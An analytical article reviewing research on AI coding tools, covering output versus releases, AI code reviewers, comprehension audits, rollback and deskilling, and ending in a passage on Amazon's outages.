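If review limits how much software a team can produce, large gains in writing code should lead to smaller gains in released software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a worse comparison group because many of them were using AI privately.

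The researchers distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. For developers who adopted all three, the estimated output as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been was:

| Stage | Output with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
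| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Accounts of this paper quote different numbers, partly because they refer to different tools. MIT Sloan's summary gives cumulative increases of 180 percent in coding activity (commits), 50 percent in projects and 30 percent in releases. Other accounts give 741 percent more lines of code and 20 percent more releases, which the original paper reports as the effects of interactive agents alone. A blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), attributes these latter effects to autonomous agents and adds that they confirm review is the limiting step.

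Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. A simplified version for one stage, with equal weight on both, is

Y = (½·A^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3).

Here A is what the previous stage delivers, H is human effort and Y is the result. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which means that A and H can't easily replace each other. If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling A while H stays at 1 raises Y to only about 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code can't raise Y above 1.26, because someone still has to do the human work.

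The pattern fits a bottleneck in human work but doesn't show that review is the bottleneck. Most of the drop, from 17.3 times the lines to 2.8 times the commits, happens before a colleague would normally see the code. AI tools may write longer code for the same task, and developers may discard much of it. Review could account for some of the later drop, from 2.5 times the pull requests to 1.3 times the releases, but so could developers putting more changes into each release. Demirer and colleagues did not vary how anyone reviewed code, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. More new apps appeared in the app stores they examined, but total use of new apps did not increase.

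The two studies of output measure different things, so a company can't tell from them what it would gain by loosening review. At the company He and colleagues studied, merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled while human review decreased, but the researchers had no release records. The company's managers could meet their target without knowing how much finished software the extra pull requests produced.

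### Testing whether anyone understands the code

Review rates, comments and releases are only indirect evidence of how well reviewers catch faults. Neither He and colleagues nor the two teams that studied public repositories counted the faults that people found and missed. Measuring this directly would require planting errors in AI-written pull requests.

Bodkin and colleagues cite two relevant studies. McIntosh and colleagues (2014) found that participation in code review predicted how many defects surfaced after release in large open-source projects, but this was a correlation and predates AI-written code. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments in which developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster.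 A developer who learns a system mainly through AI may therefore be less able to review changes to it, although the experiments did not test how well developers reviewed code.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test whether people still understand what they approve. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, studies it, and calls in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of up to about 90 minutes. They must explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions. The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. If the team fails, the organisation must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem.

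A fictional case in the paper shows what such an audit could reveal. A team has built a system that runs many experiments and automatically promotes the best result. People have reviewed every pull request, and the process measures all look good. The auditor asks how the system ranks an experiment that stopped early, and the team leader says the system excludes it. But the code fills in missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so the system could promote an experiment that crashed. The team fails the audit because nobody present can say whether this has happened.

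The auditors would examine only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail and the auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 10 percent of the work would fail an audit (f = 0.1), 22 audits have a 1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90 chance of finding at least one failure. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance. A sample of this size would reveal a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss a single dangerous gap.

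The prospect of an audit might also change how people review. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. It is unknown whether developers with twice as many pull requests to review would respond the same way. They would need time to read the code, and if an employer introduced audits without reducing the workload, reviewers might become more anxious without understanding the code any better.

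Passing an audit would not show that a team catches errors. In another fictional case, an engineer repeats a test after a strange result and reports only the second run, giving a faulty argument for ignoring the first. The team still passes, because the engineer can explain what happened and recognises the weakness when questioned. Bodkin and colleagues designed the grade to measure understanding, not the quality of the work. An employer that wants to know how many faults its reviewers find would need to test that separately.

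Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the audits are untested in practice and that the grading rules are immature. They designed the audits for the companies building the most advanced AI, and leave a version for ordinary software teams to further research. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at one AI company over about three months, which would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. Two auditors would grade each team independently, with a target of at least 90 percent agreement. The pilot could show how much time the audits take and whether auditors agree. If the auditors found few gaps, however, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their code well or the audits had missed gaps.

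## Automated reviewers as a check on code

Many software teams now have an AI system review their pull requests, including those another AI system wrote. At the company He and colleagues studied, most pull requests were getting an AI review by 2026. An automated reviewer can keep up with a growing number of pull requests, but it protects the product only if it finds faults that people would have missed and someone then fixes them.

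### How an AI reviewer works

On GitHub, a team can add an AI reviewer by putting a short configuration file in the project's repository. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, examined 16 popular tools of this kind. A tool typically runs when someone opens a pull request or adds code to it, but a team can set it to run only when a developer attaches a certain label. It sends the changed lines to a language model with instructions and posts the model's answer as comments. The simplest tools post one comment on the whole pull request. Others comment on each file or on each block of changed lines, which is closest to what a human reviewer does.

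Tools differ in what they give the model to read beyond the changed lines. Most of the 16 tools added some background, such as the title and description of the pull request. CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer with more than 200,000 installations by March 2026, uses much more. It maps how the parts of the repository depend on each other, runs more than 25 conventional checking programs, and looks up past issue reports and developers' earlier feedback, according to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026). This extra material matters because a new line can look correct on its own and still break something in another file.

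Whoever opened the pull request usually decides whether to act on an AI reviewer's comment, argue with it or ignore it. The AI's review doesn't normally count as an approval, so a project that requires one still needs a person to give it. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from a collection of AI-written code. Those that only AI had reviewed contained comments but never a formal approval or a formal request for changes.

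Some companies let software approve code as well. Meta's system, RADAR, puts each proposed change through a series of checks, which *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* describes:

1. RADAR identifies who or what wrote the change and whether that kind of change is eligible.
2. Fixed rules and a machine-learned risk score filter out changes that look dangerous.
3. A language model reviews the code.
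4. Conventional automated checks validate the result, and RADAR merges the change if it qualifies.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that Meta's RADAR system had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000, or about 62 percent. Meta introduced RADAR after changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year and the share getting timely review fell.

Meta concludes that RADAR can relieve reviewers without compromising production safety during a gradual rollout. This is a company's claim about its own system. Even if only 1 in 1,000 automatically merged changes caused a failure, compared with 5 in 1,000 of those that people review, the automated review might be no better than the human one, because RADAR picks the changes least likely to fail under any kind of review.

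### An experiment with seeded errors

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) measured how many faults developers find with and without an AI review. The AI was GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so its detection rate is now mainly of historical interest. The experiment's findings about reviewers' attention may be less dated.

The 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were working developers. They reviewed small programs, such as a to-do list manager, in Java or Python. The researchers had seeded 48 errors across 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to faulty logic. One program, for example, used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert to hexadecimal.

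Each participant was assigned three programs to review, one in each condition. In the first, they had no AI review. In the second, they started from GPT-4's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. In the third, they started from comments that identified every seeded error. The researchers had written these comments themselves but told participants that an AI had written them. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

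| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Time taken (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The AI reviews saved no time and made no clear difference to reviewers' confidence. Reviewers kept 89 percent of GPT-4's comments on average, which explains why their reviews were longer, but the additional issues were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two independent developers gave the seeded errors an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's other comments an average of 1.6.

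It is surprising that GPT-4's comments didn't raise the share of seeded errors found. Before anyone edited them, they already covered 42 percent of those errors on average. If a person finds 50 percent and the AI independently finds 42 percent, the two together should find about

1 − (0.50 × 0.58) = 0.71,

or 71 percent. The actual figure was 50 percent. Perhaps GPT-4 mostly found the errors that people notice anyway, or perhaps people searched less once they had its comments.

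There is some evidence for the second explanation. Participants commented on 484 different lines of code across all reviews without AI, 371 with GPT-4's comments, and 407 with the complete review, although individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition. Reviewers with an AI review tended to focus on the code it had flagged, so they differed less in where they looked than reviewers working alone. A team that assigns two people to a risky change would lose some of the benefit if both started from the same AI comments.

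Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has finished. This is a sensible precaution, but they didn't test it. Their experiment was also small. By their regression, the odds of finding a seeded error with GPT-4's help could be from half to twice the odds without it. If people find 50 percent of the errors alone, they would find between 33 and 66 percent with GPT-4. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because this calculation treats errors found by the same reviewer as independent.

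The experiment also does not show how well reviewers reject bad advice. In the complete review, every comment about a seeded error was correct, so participants were right to accept it. A condition with deliberately false comments would have shown whether participants were checking the comments or just trusting them.

### Trials in companies

*Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-week trial on public code at Mozilla and private code at the games company Ubisoft, covering 587 reviews by 59 reviewers. An assistant built on GPT-4o suggested comments to the reviewer, who decided which to pass on to the author. Reviewers accepted 8.1 percent of the suggestions at Mozilla and 7.2 percent at Ubisoft. They marked another 14.6 percent at Mozilla and 20.5 percent at Ubisoft as useful tips, according to the paper's abstract.

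About four-fifths of the suggestions concerned how the code functioned, and reviewers accepted only about 5 percent of those. They accepted about 18 percent of suggestions to refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. The assistant was thus least convincing on functional problems, which include the most damaging faults. It added little time to reviews, a median of 43 seconds per proposed change. At Ubisoft, the comments that reviewers accepted led to revisions about as often as human comments did (74 and 73 percent). Human filtering therefore left comments worth acting on, but it removed more than nine in ten of the assistant's comments.

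At the home appliance maker Beko, a review tool running on a GPT-4 model sent comments directly to the developer who wrote the code. In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024) analysed 4,335 pull requests in three projects, 1,568 of them from after the tool's introduction. Developers marked 73.8 percent of 1,408 labelled comments as "resolved", meaning they had implemented the suggestion.

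The rates at Beko and Mozilla can't be used to rank the tools because they measure different decisions by different people. Beko's rate was about ten times higher, but its developers didn't necessarily value the tool ten times as much. A company rule required pull request authors to label each comment before closing the request. Choosing "resolved" was convenient for those in a hurry, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have used the label loosely. At Mozilla and Ubisoft, reviewers could simply leave a suggestion out.

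The average time to close a pull request at Beko rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an automated reviewer. But it fell by about half in one project and rose by at least half in the other two. The overall average also depends on how many pull requests each project contributed in each period, and the summer holidays may have slowed work in the later one. Human reviewers wrote about as many comments as before (0.28 per pull request, compared with 0.31), and the tool added an average of 3.65.

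In a survey, 14 of 22 Beko developers said the tool had slightly improved code quality. One warned that reviewers might assume the tool had flagged every problem. That assumption would narrow their attention in the same way that Tufano and colleagues observed.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two ways of presenting an AI's help to code reviewers at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten employees each reviewed two of the company's pull requests. For one, the AI gave them a summary and pointed out possible problems before they began, while for the other it answered only when asked. The researchers alternated which pull request got which kind of help.

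Aðalsteinsson and colleagues studied how developers experienced the tool. They didn't measure faults or time, although their design could have tested whether seeing the AI's comments first makes people miss faults. Participants generally preferred to have the AI go first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One worried about concentrating on the AI's suggestions and missing something else, and proposed reviewing the code first and then asking the AI for any further issues. A company can't choose between the two orders from preferences alone, since people may prefer the one that lets them check less.

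### What happens to comments in public projects

In a later study with far more comments, Sun and colleagues compared 4,486 AI comments with 1,166 human comments from the same 51 public repositories and the same periods. Between 0.9 and 19.2 percent of AI comments led to a code change, depending on the tool, compared with 60 percent of human comments. The two tools that commented on specific blocks of code prompted changes more often than the two that commented on whole files.

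Much of this gap comes from how freely the tools comment. The most popular one posted a comment for each file it reviewed, and 40 percent of its comments contained no specific suggestion. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included code or had been requested by a developer. Requested comments may have led to more changes mainly because developers who ask for a review probably intend to use it.

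Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, covered newer tools in a study of 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. They counted how often developers adopted code that a reviewer had proposed:

| | Suggestions | Share adopted | Number adopted (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | 88,011 | 16.6% | 14,600 |
| Human reviewers | 25,673 | 56.5% | 14,500 |

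An AI suggestion was much less likely than a human one to be worth adopting, but the AI reviewers contributed as many adopted changes as people did. They also made more than 73,000 other suggestions that someone had to assess or ignore. The adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of the code more than the human ones did, which may make it harder to maintain.

The same data include 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed code that an AI had written. In 94 percent of them, the same system wrote and reviewed the code. A system that misunderstood the task when writing the code may repeat the misunderstanding when reviewing it. Zhong and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

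Lin and colleagues classified 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers had replied to between September 2023 and September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4 percent, discussed 7.3 percent with colleagues and rejected 56.3 percent.

Developers had answered only 9 percent of the 332,693 CodeRabbit comments in the projects, so the 36.4 percent acceptance rate describes a small and probably unusual sample. Some of the unanswered comments may have led developers to fix the code without replying, and others may have gone unread. The true acceptance rate is about 3 percent if developers accepted none of the unanswered comments and 94 percent if they accepted all of them, though neither extreme is likely.

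In 42 percent of rejections, CodeRabbit's comment was valid but didn't suit the developer's intentions. One developer, for instance, had deliberately left out error handling in a prototype. In the other 58 percent, the comment was invalid, mostly because the fault didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned of an endless loop, and the developer explained that the server already prevented it. Comments about functional problems were more often invalid than those about maintainability. A WirelessCar employee said that people who get too many false alarms stop reading and miss the real issues.

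These labels reflect the developer's judgment. If CodeRabbit identified a real fault and the developer wrongly dismissed it, the study would count the comment as bad even though the developer made the mistake. CodeRabbit's acceptance rate also rose by about half a percentage point a month, so the average understates how it performed by the end of the period.

Chowdhury and colleagues found that authors or maintainers merged 45 percent of the 281 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68 percent of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. They blame noisy AI comments for part of the gap, because 60 percent of the abandoned AI-reviewed pull requests had few comments about important problems. But they didn't score the comments on the merged ones, which may have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also have left a pull request to the AI because they had no interest in merging it. A low merge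 rate also isn't necessarily bad, because good reviewers keep bad code from being merged.

They compare their results with the claims of companies that sell these tools. One vendor, Qodo, reported from a survey of 609 developers that 81 percent of users saw better code quality. It also said that 80 percent of pull requests got no human comments when AI review was on. Qodo has a commercial interest in both figures, and the second is ambiguous. As with a silent approval, a lack of comments could mean that reviewers found no problems or that they didn't look closely.

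*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), the largest of these studies, followed 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects as the projects moved from purely human review to review with AI agents. Projects reached decisions faster when an agent started the review or several agents took part, but the study found no matching improvement in review quality. Because teams chose when to use the agents, they may have used them on simpler changes, which would make the agents look faster than they are.

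### Randomised trials at Meta

Large companies can test a review tool by giving it to a random group of employees. Meta did this with a system that proposes a correction after a human reviewer has commented on the code. In the first two experiments, according to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), one group saw corrections written by GPT-4o and a control group saw none. Meta monitored how long reviews took, found regressions in a safety trial, and did not give that version to more people.

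Such trials are worth running because an offline test can show that a model writes correct fixes, but only a comparison with ordinary work will show whether those fixes get in reviewers' way.

The trial varied the help given for fixing problems that people had already found, so it does not measure how well an AI reviewer detects faults. It was meant to rule out harmful side effects such as slower reviews, and even a successful result would not have shown whether fewer faults reached the product.

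Meta then released a smaller and a larger model without a control group, so that everyone could use the best available version immediately. It argues that it can spot any regression by monitoring all reviews. Monitoring would reveal a sudden slowdown, but without a control group, a gradual effect of the tool is hard to distinguish from other changes in how people work.

### Why acceptance doesn't measure detection

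The table lists the main results of these studies by measure. A dash means the measure is not among a study's main results. The WirelessCar study is absent because it collected opinions and observations.

| Study | Comments accepted | Code changed | Time or merging | Faults caught | Escaped defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufano and colleagues | 89% | – | 42 minutes per review with GPT-4, 37 without | 50% with or without GPT-4 | – |
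| Olewicki and colleagues | 8.1% (Mozilla), 7.2% (Ubisoft) | After 74% of accepted comments (Ubisoft) | 43 extra seconds per change | – | – |
| Cihan and colleagues | 73.8% of labelled comments | – | Time to close rose from 5 h 52 min to 8 h 20 min | – | – |
| Sun and colleagues | – | After 0.9–19.2% of AI comments, 60% of human ones | – | – | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | – | 16.6% of AI suggestions, 56.5% of human ones | – | – | – |
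| Lin and colleagues | 36.4% of comments with a reply | – | – | – | – |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | – | – | 45% merged after AI review, 68% after human review | – | – |
| *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* | – | – | Faster decisions in some projects | – | – |
| *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* | – | – | Regressions in a safety trial | – | – |
| *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* | – | – | More than 331,000 changes merged by RADAR | – | No harm to production safety, by Meta's account |

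Most of the results concern what people did with the tool's comments. The acceptance rate is easy to calculate because the records include how many comments were posted and how many were accepted. The detection rate, the share of all faults in the code that the tool found, cannot be calculated for an ordinary pull request because nobody knows how many faults it contains.

The two rates can point in opposite directions. Suppose a month's pull requests contain 10 serious faults, and a company tries two tools on them:

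| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 100 | 20 |
| Comments accepted | 80 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 40% |
| Serious faults among the accepted comments | 1 | 8 |
| Share of the 10 serious faults caught | 10% | 80% |

Almost all of Tool A's accepted comments are about unclear names and duplicated code. These comments may improve the program, but Tool A misses 9 of the 10 serious faults. Tool B is by far the better safeguard, although it annoys developers by raising more false alarms than useful comments. A manager who compared acceptance rates would still buy Tool A, because developers accept a larger share of its comments.

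Even the detection rate doesn't show how much a tool adds to human review. If the company's reviewers would have found 7 of the 8 faults Tool B detected anyway, the tool stops only one extra fault from escaping. The net gain might be zero if reviewers check less carefully because they have the tool and miss a different fault. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to take that possibility seriously.

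A company can use its own records to get a rough upper limit on the share of serious faults its AI reviewer catches, if it traces those faults back to the pull requests that introduced them. Suppose that over three months the AI reviewer identified 8 serious faults, human reviewers found 5 that it missed, and 7 more surfaced after release. The AI caught 8 of the 20 known faults, or 40 percent. The true rate is the same or lower, because the AI also missed any faults that nobody has discovered yet.

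## Undoing AI errors and working without the AI

Some faults will get past every reviewer, human or automated. How much harm they do depends on whether someone can reverse the bad output, switch off the AI that produced it, and do the work by hand while it is off.

### Rolling back code

Developers roll back a change by restoring the previous version of the software. They need an intact copy of that version, changes small enough to remove one at a time, and someone with the authority to act before the cause is known. Databases are a common obstacle. For example, if an update to a shop's software merges customers' first and last names into one field, developers can restore the old code in minutes, but that code needs two fields that no longer exist. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute, dar poate crea probleme* mentions this risk in its account of AI agents that repair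 software.

A company without a working rollback will usually have records of long gaps between finding a fault and restoring service, or of failed rollbacks. A low number of reverts is weaker evidence, because developers may prefer to patch faults rather than revert.

Rollback matters more as AI increases the number of changes. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the company's response to this growth included changes to its testing and rollback capacity. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams, analysed 28 million runs for its 2026 report. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, only 70.8 percent of runs on teams' main branches succeeded, the lowest share in five years, and recovering from a failure took 72 minutes on average. These runs include code written without AI, and a failed test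 often stops a fault before users see it, so the figures show more repair work but not necessarily more harm.

### What the DORA surveys show about rollback

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has asked developers directly about rollback. Nearly 5,000 technology professionals answered its survey for *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) in June and July 2025. DORA scored each person's AI adoption by how much they relied on AI, how much they trusted its output and how often they turned to it with a problem. People with higher scores reported that their teams delivered changes faster but had more instability, meaning more deployments that needed immediate repair and more unplanned deployments after incidents.

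DORA then tested whether 15 working practices were associated with larger benefits from AI, and found substantial evidence for seven. One was strong version control, which means keeping a usable history of every change. Higher AI adoption was associated with better team performance among people who often used rollback (returning to an earlier version), but there was no clear relation among those who rarely used it.

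Frequent rollback was not directly associated with less instability, partly because DORA counts a deployment as failed if it needs immediate intervention, and a rollback is an intervention. A team that undoes a faulty change in two minutes and a team that needs two days both record one failure. Recovery time would distinguish them, but DORA combines it with delivery speed and does not report it separately in its rollback analysis. "Team performance" is the respondents' own rating of how well their team works together.

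Even a precise measure would not establish the cause. Suppose half of all teams are well run, and AI raises the performance of those teams by 10 points and of the others by 2, whether or not they use rollback. If 80 percent of the well-run teams and 20 percent of the others use rollback often, the average gain from AI will be 8.4 points among frequent users of rollback and 3.6 points among the rest. A survey of these teams would show the pattern DORA found, even though rollback had no effect.

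DORA adjusts for the differences between respondents that it measured, but good management is hard to measure in a questionnaire. The survey also took place only once, so it can't show whether rollback came before or after good performance. DORA acknowledges the problem in a note, saying it now speaks of comparisons instead of effects. Its summary still overstates the evidence by calling the seven practices "proven" to amplify AI's benefits.

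In June 2026 DORA published findings on the return on investment in AI coding tools. According to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」* (2026), DORA warns of an early dip in productivity while teams learn the tools, spend more time verifying code and expand their testing and approval. The findings help a company set a budget, but they don't test whether rollback limits damage.

### Reopening a rejected application

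Reversing a hiring decision is harder because the employer may already have given the job to someone else. To reverse one, the employer needs the original application, the AI's score, the version of the AI that produced it, and a recruiter with the authority to reinstate the applicant. The appeal also has to finish before the vacancy closes. If appeals take three weeks and vacancies close after two, an appeal can't get anyone the job they applied for.

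An employer that discovers a fault should also be able to find everyone the fault affected. Suppose a screening system misread foreign degrees for three months. If the employer stored each score with the date and the system version, it can search for the affected applicants and reassess them. Without those records, it can help only applicants who complain.

Judging a fallback by the complaints it handles can make it look much better than it is. If an AI wrongly rejects 100 applicants, 10 of them appeal, and a recruiter reinstates 8, she has corrected 80 percent of the errors that reached her but only 8 percent of all the wrongful rejections.

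None of the hiring studies discussed so far measured how often a reopened application leads to a better decision, or how long the correction takes. The studies by Zhou and colleagues came closest. They added a manager's review after an AI rejection, but the benefit they reported was that applicants thought better of the organisation. Requests for an alternative process under New York's law are no substitute, because employers can refuse most of them.

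### Switching the tool off

Switching off an AI stops new errors but leaves the old ones in place. Faulty code stays in the product, and recruiters may keep using interview questions and scoring rubrics that the AI wrote. A company therefore needs a list of what the AI has produced and which systems depend on it. It also needs a named person who can stop the AI and a rule for when to do so. Without these, the AI keeps running while managers discuss who should decide, or another program fails because it was waiting for a score from the AI.

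If an employer switches off a ranking system after it has scored 600 of 1,000 applications and recruiters judge the other 400, applicants for the same job will be judged by different standards unless the recruiters also reread the first 600. The hiring studies give no evidence on how employers handle this, and no one measured the quality of hiring at the employer that withdrew its tools from New York City.

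Researchers can't easily ask companies to switch off their AI tools, so bans and outages are valuable as natural experiments, in which an outside event creates the comparison. Studies of this kind are uncommon. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of developers' productivity, including ten randomised trials and only two natural experiments. All 14 measured completion time, the number of commits or lines of code, none of which would show how well a team recovers from an error.

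The best-known opportunity to study work without the AI came in 2023, when Italy abruptly banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares open-source developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, both when the Italians lost access and when they regained it. It covers 88,022 GitHub users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) studies the same ban, and its preferred measure of output is software releases. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) adds a measure of quality, the share of a developer's pull requests that project owners accepted.

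These comparisons estimate what developers lose without ChatGPT, but they can't show whether a fallback plan helps, because everyone in Italy lost access at once, prepared or not. To test that, a researcher would need to know which teams had a plan and compare their losses with those of similar teams that had none. Developers could also have switched to other AI tools, which would hide part of the loss. And in 2023 developers typically consulted a chatbot while writing code, whereas AI now writes most of the code at the company He and colleagues studied, so any losses during the ban are a poor guide to what such a company would lose without AI today.

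### Doing the work by hand

People can take over from an AI only if there are enough of them to do the work. Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications a month and an AI passes 300 of them to a recruiter, who spends two minutes on each. That takes her 10 hours a month. Reviewing all 2,000 would take about 67 hours, and an employer that has since cut its recruiting team to match the smaller workload would not have enough recruiters to do it. The shortage would soon be obvious if applications piled up, but it would be harder to notice if recruiters kept up by skimming or by rejecting everyone without a certain degree.

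Workers also need the skill to do the job without the AI, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson et al., 2025) reports the most encouraging result, from a call centre where an AI suggested replies to customers. When the AI was down, workers who had used it were still faster than before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. However, speed doesn't show that their answers were right, and a worker who copes during a short outage might still struggle after months without practice.

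Developers who learn something new with an AI's help may be less able to work without the AI later. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the experiment Bodkin and colleagues cite, tested this with 52 developers. All had at least a year's experience with the programming language Python, but none had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. The AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, could write the full solution to both. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

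The group with AI scored about 50 percent and the group without it 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI did not.

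The largest gap was in debugging, the skill a developer most needs when the AI's code fails and the AI can't repair it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Their explanation is plausible, but they had not planned to compare question types.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants who had AI by how they used it:

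| Use of the AI | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the result | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

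The study is weak evidence that developers should ask the AI for explanations, because the groups were tiny and participants chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

The experiment measured how well people learn a skill, so it can't show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have. The quiz also came directly after the tasks, and people who used the library again at work might catch up. The result is most relevant to teams that adopt a new system and let AI write the code for it from the first day, because it's possible that nobody on such a team has learned to maintain it by hand.

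A company that holds a practice day without AI and simply asks people not to use it may overestimate how well its staff manage without it. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

Evidence on whether experts lose existing skills comes from medicine, where some doctors use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in which 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed 1,443 colonoscopies without the AI, some in the three months before their centres introduced it and some in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The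 95 percent interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to the AI, and they had no comparison group of centres without it over the same months. The patients may have differed between the two periods, for example because doctors used the AI for some kinds of patient and not others. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for several factors, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

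A later Norwegian trial tested the fallback more directly by taking the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and recorded how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
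|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients where these mattered.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the Norwegian study, the experienced doctors' true rate after the AI was removed could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 percent, so a fall of 5 points is still possible. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to judge them individually. The situations also differed. The Polish doctors worked without AI while it was in routine use at their centres, much like a recruiter during an outage. The Norwegian doctors knew that the AI was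 gone and may have concentrated harder.

Employers can't apply the figures from either result directly to recruiters or developers. A colonoscopy is a visual search under time pressure, and a doctor who misses a growth gets no immediate sign of it. Recruiters also get no immediate sign when they reject someone suitable, so their skill could decline without anyone noticing. No hiring study discussed so far measured recruiters before, during and after they used an AI.

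### Stricter rules after outages at Amazon

Companies often introduce new guardrails after something has gone wrong. Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* attributes about 120,000 lost orders to an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million to another on March 5.

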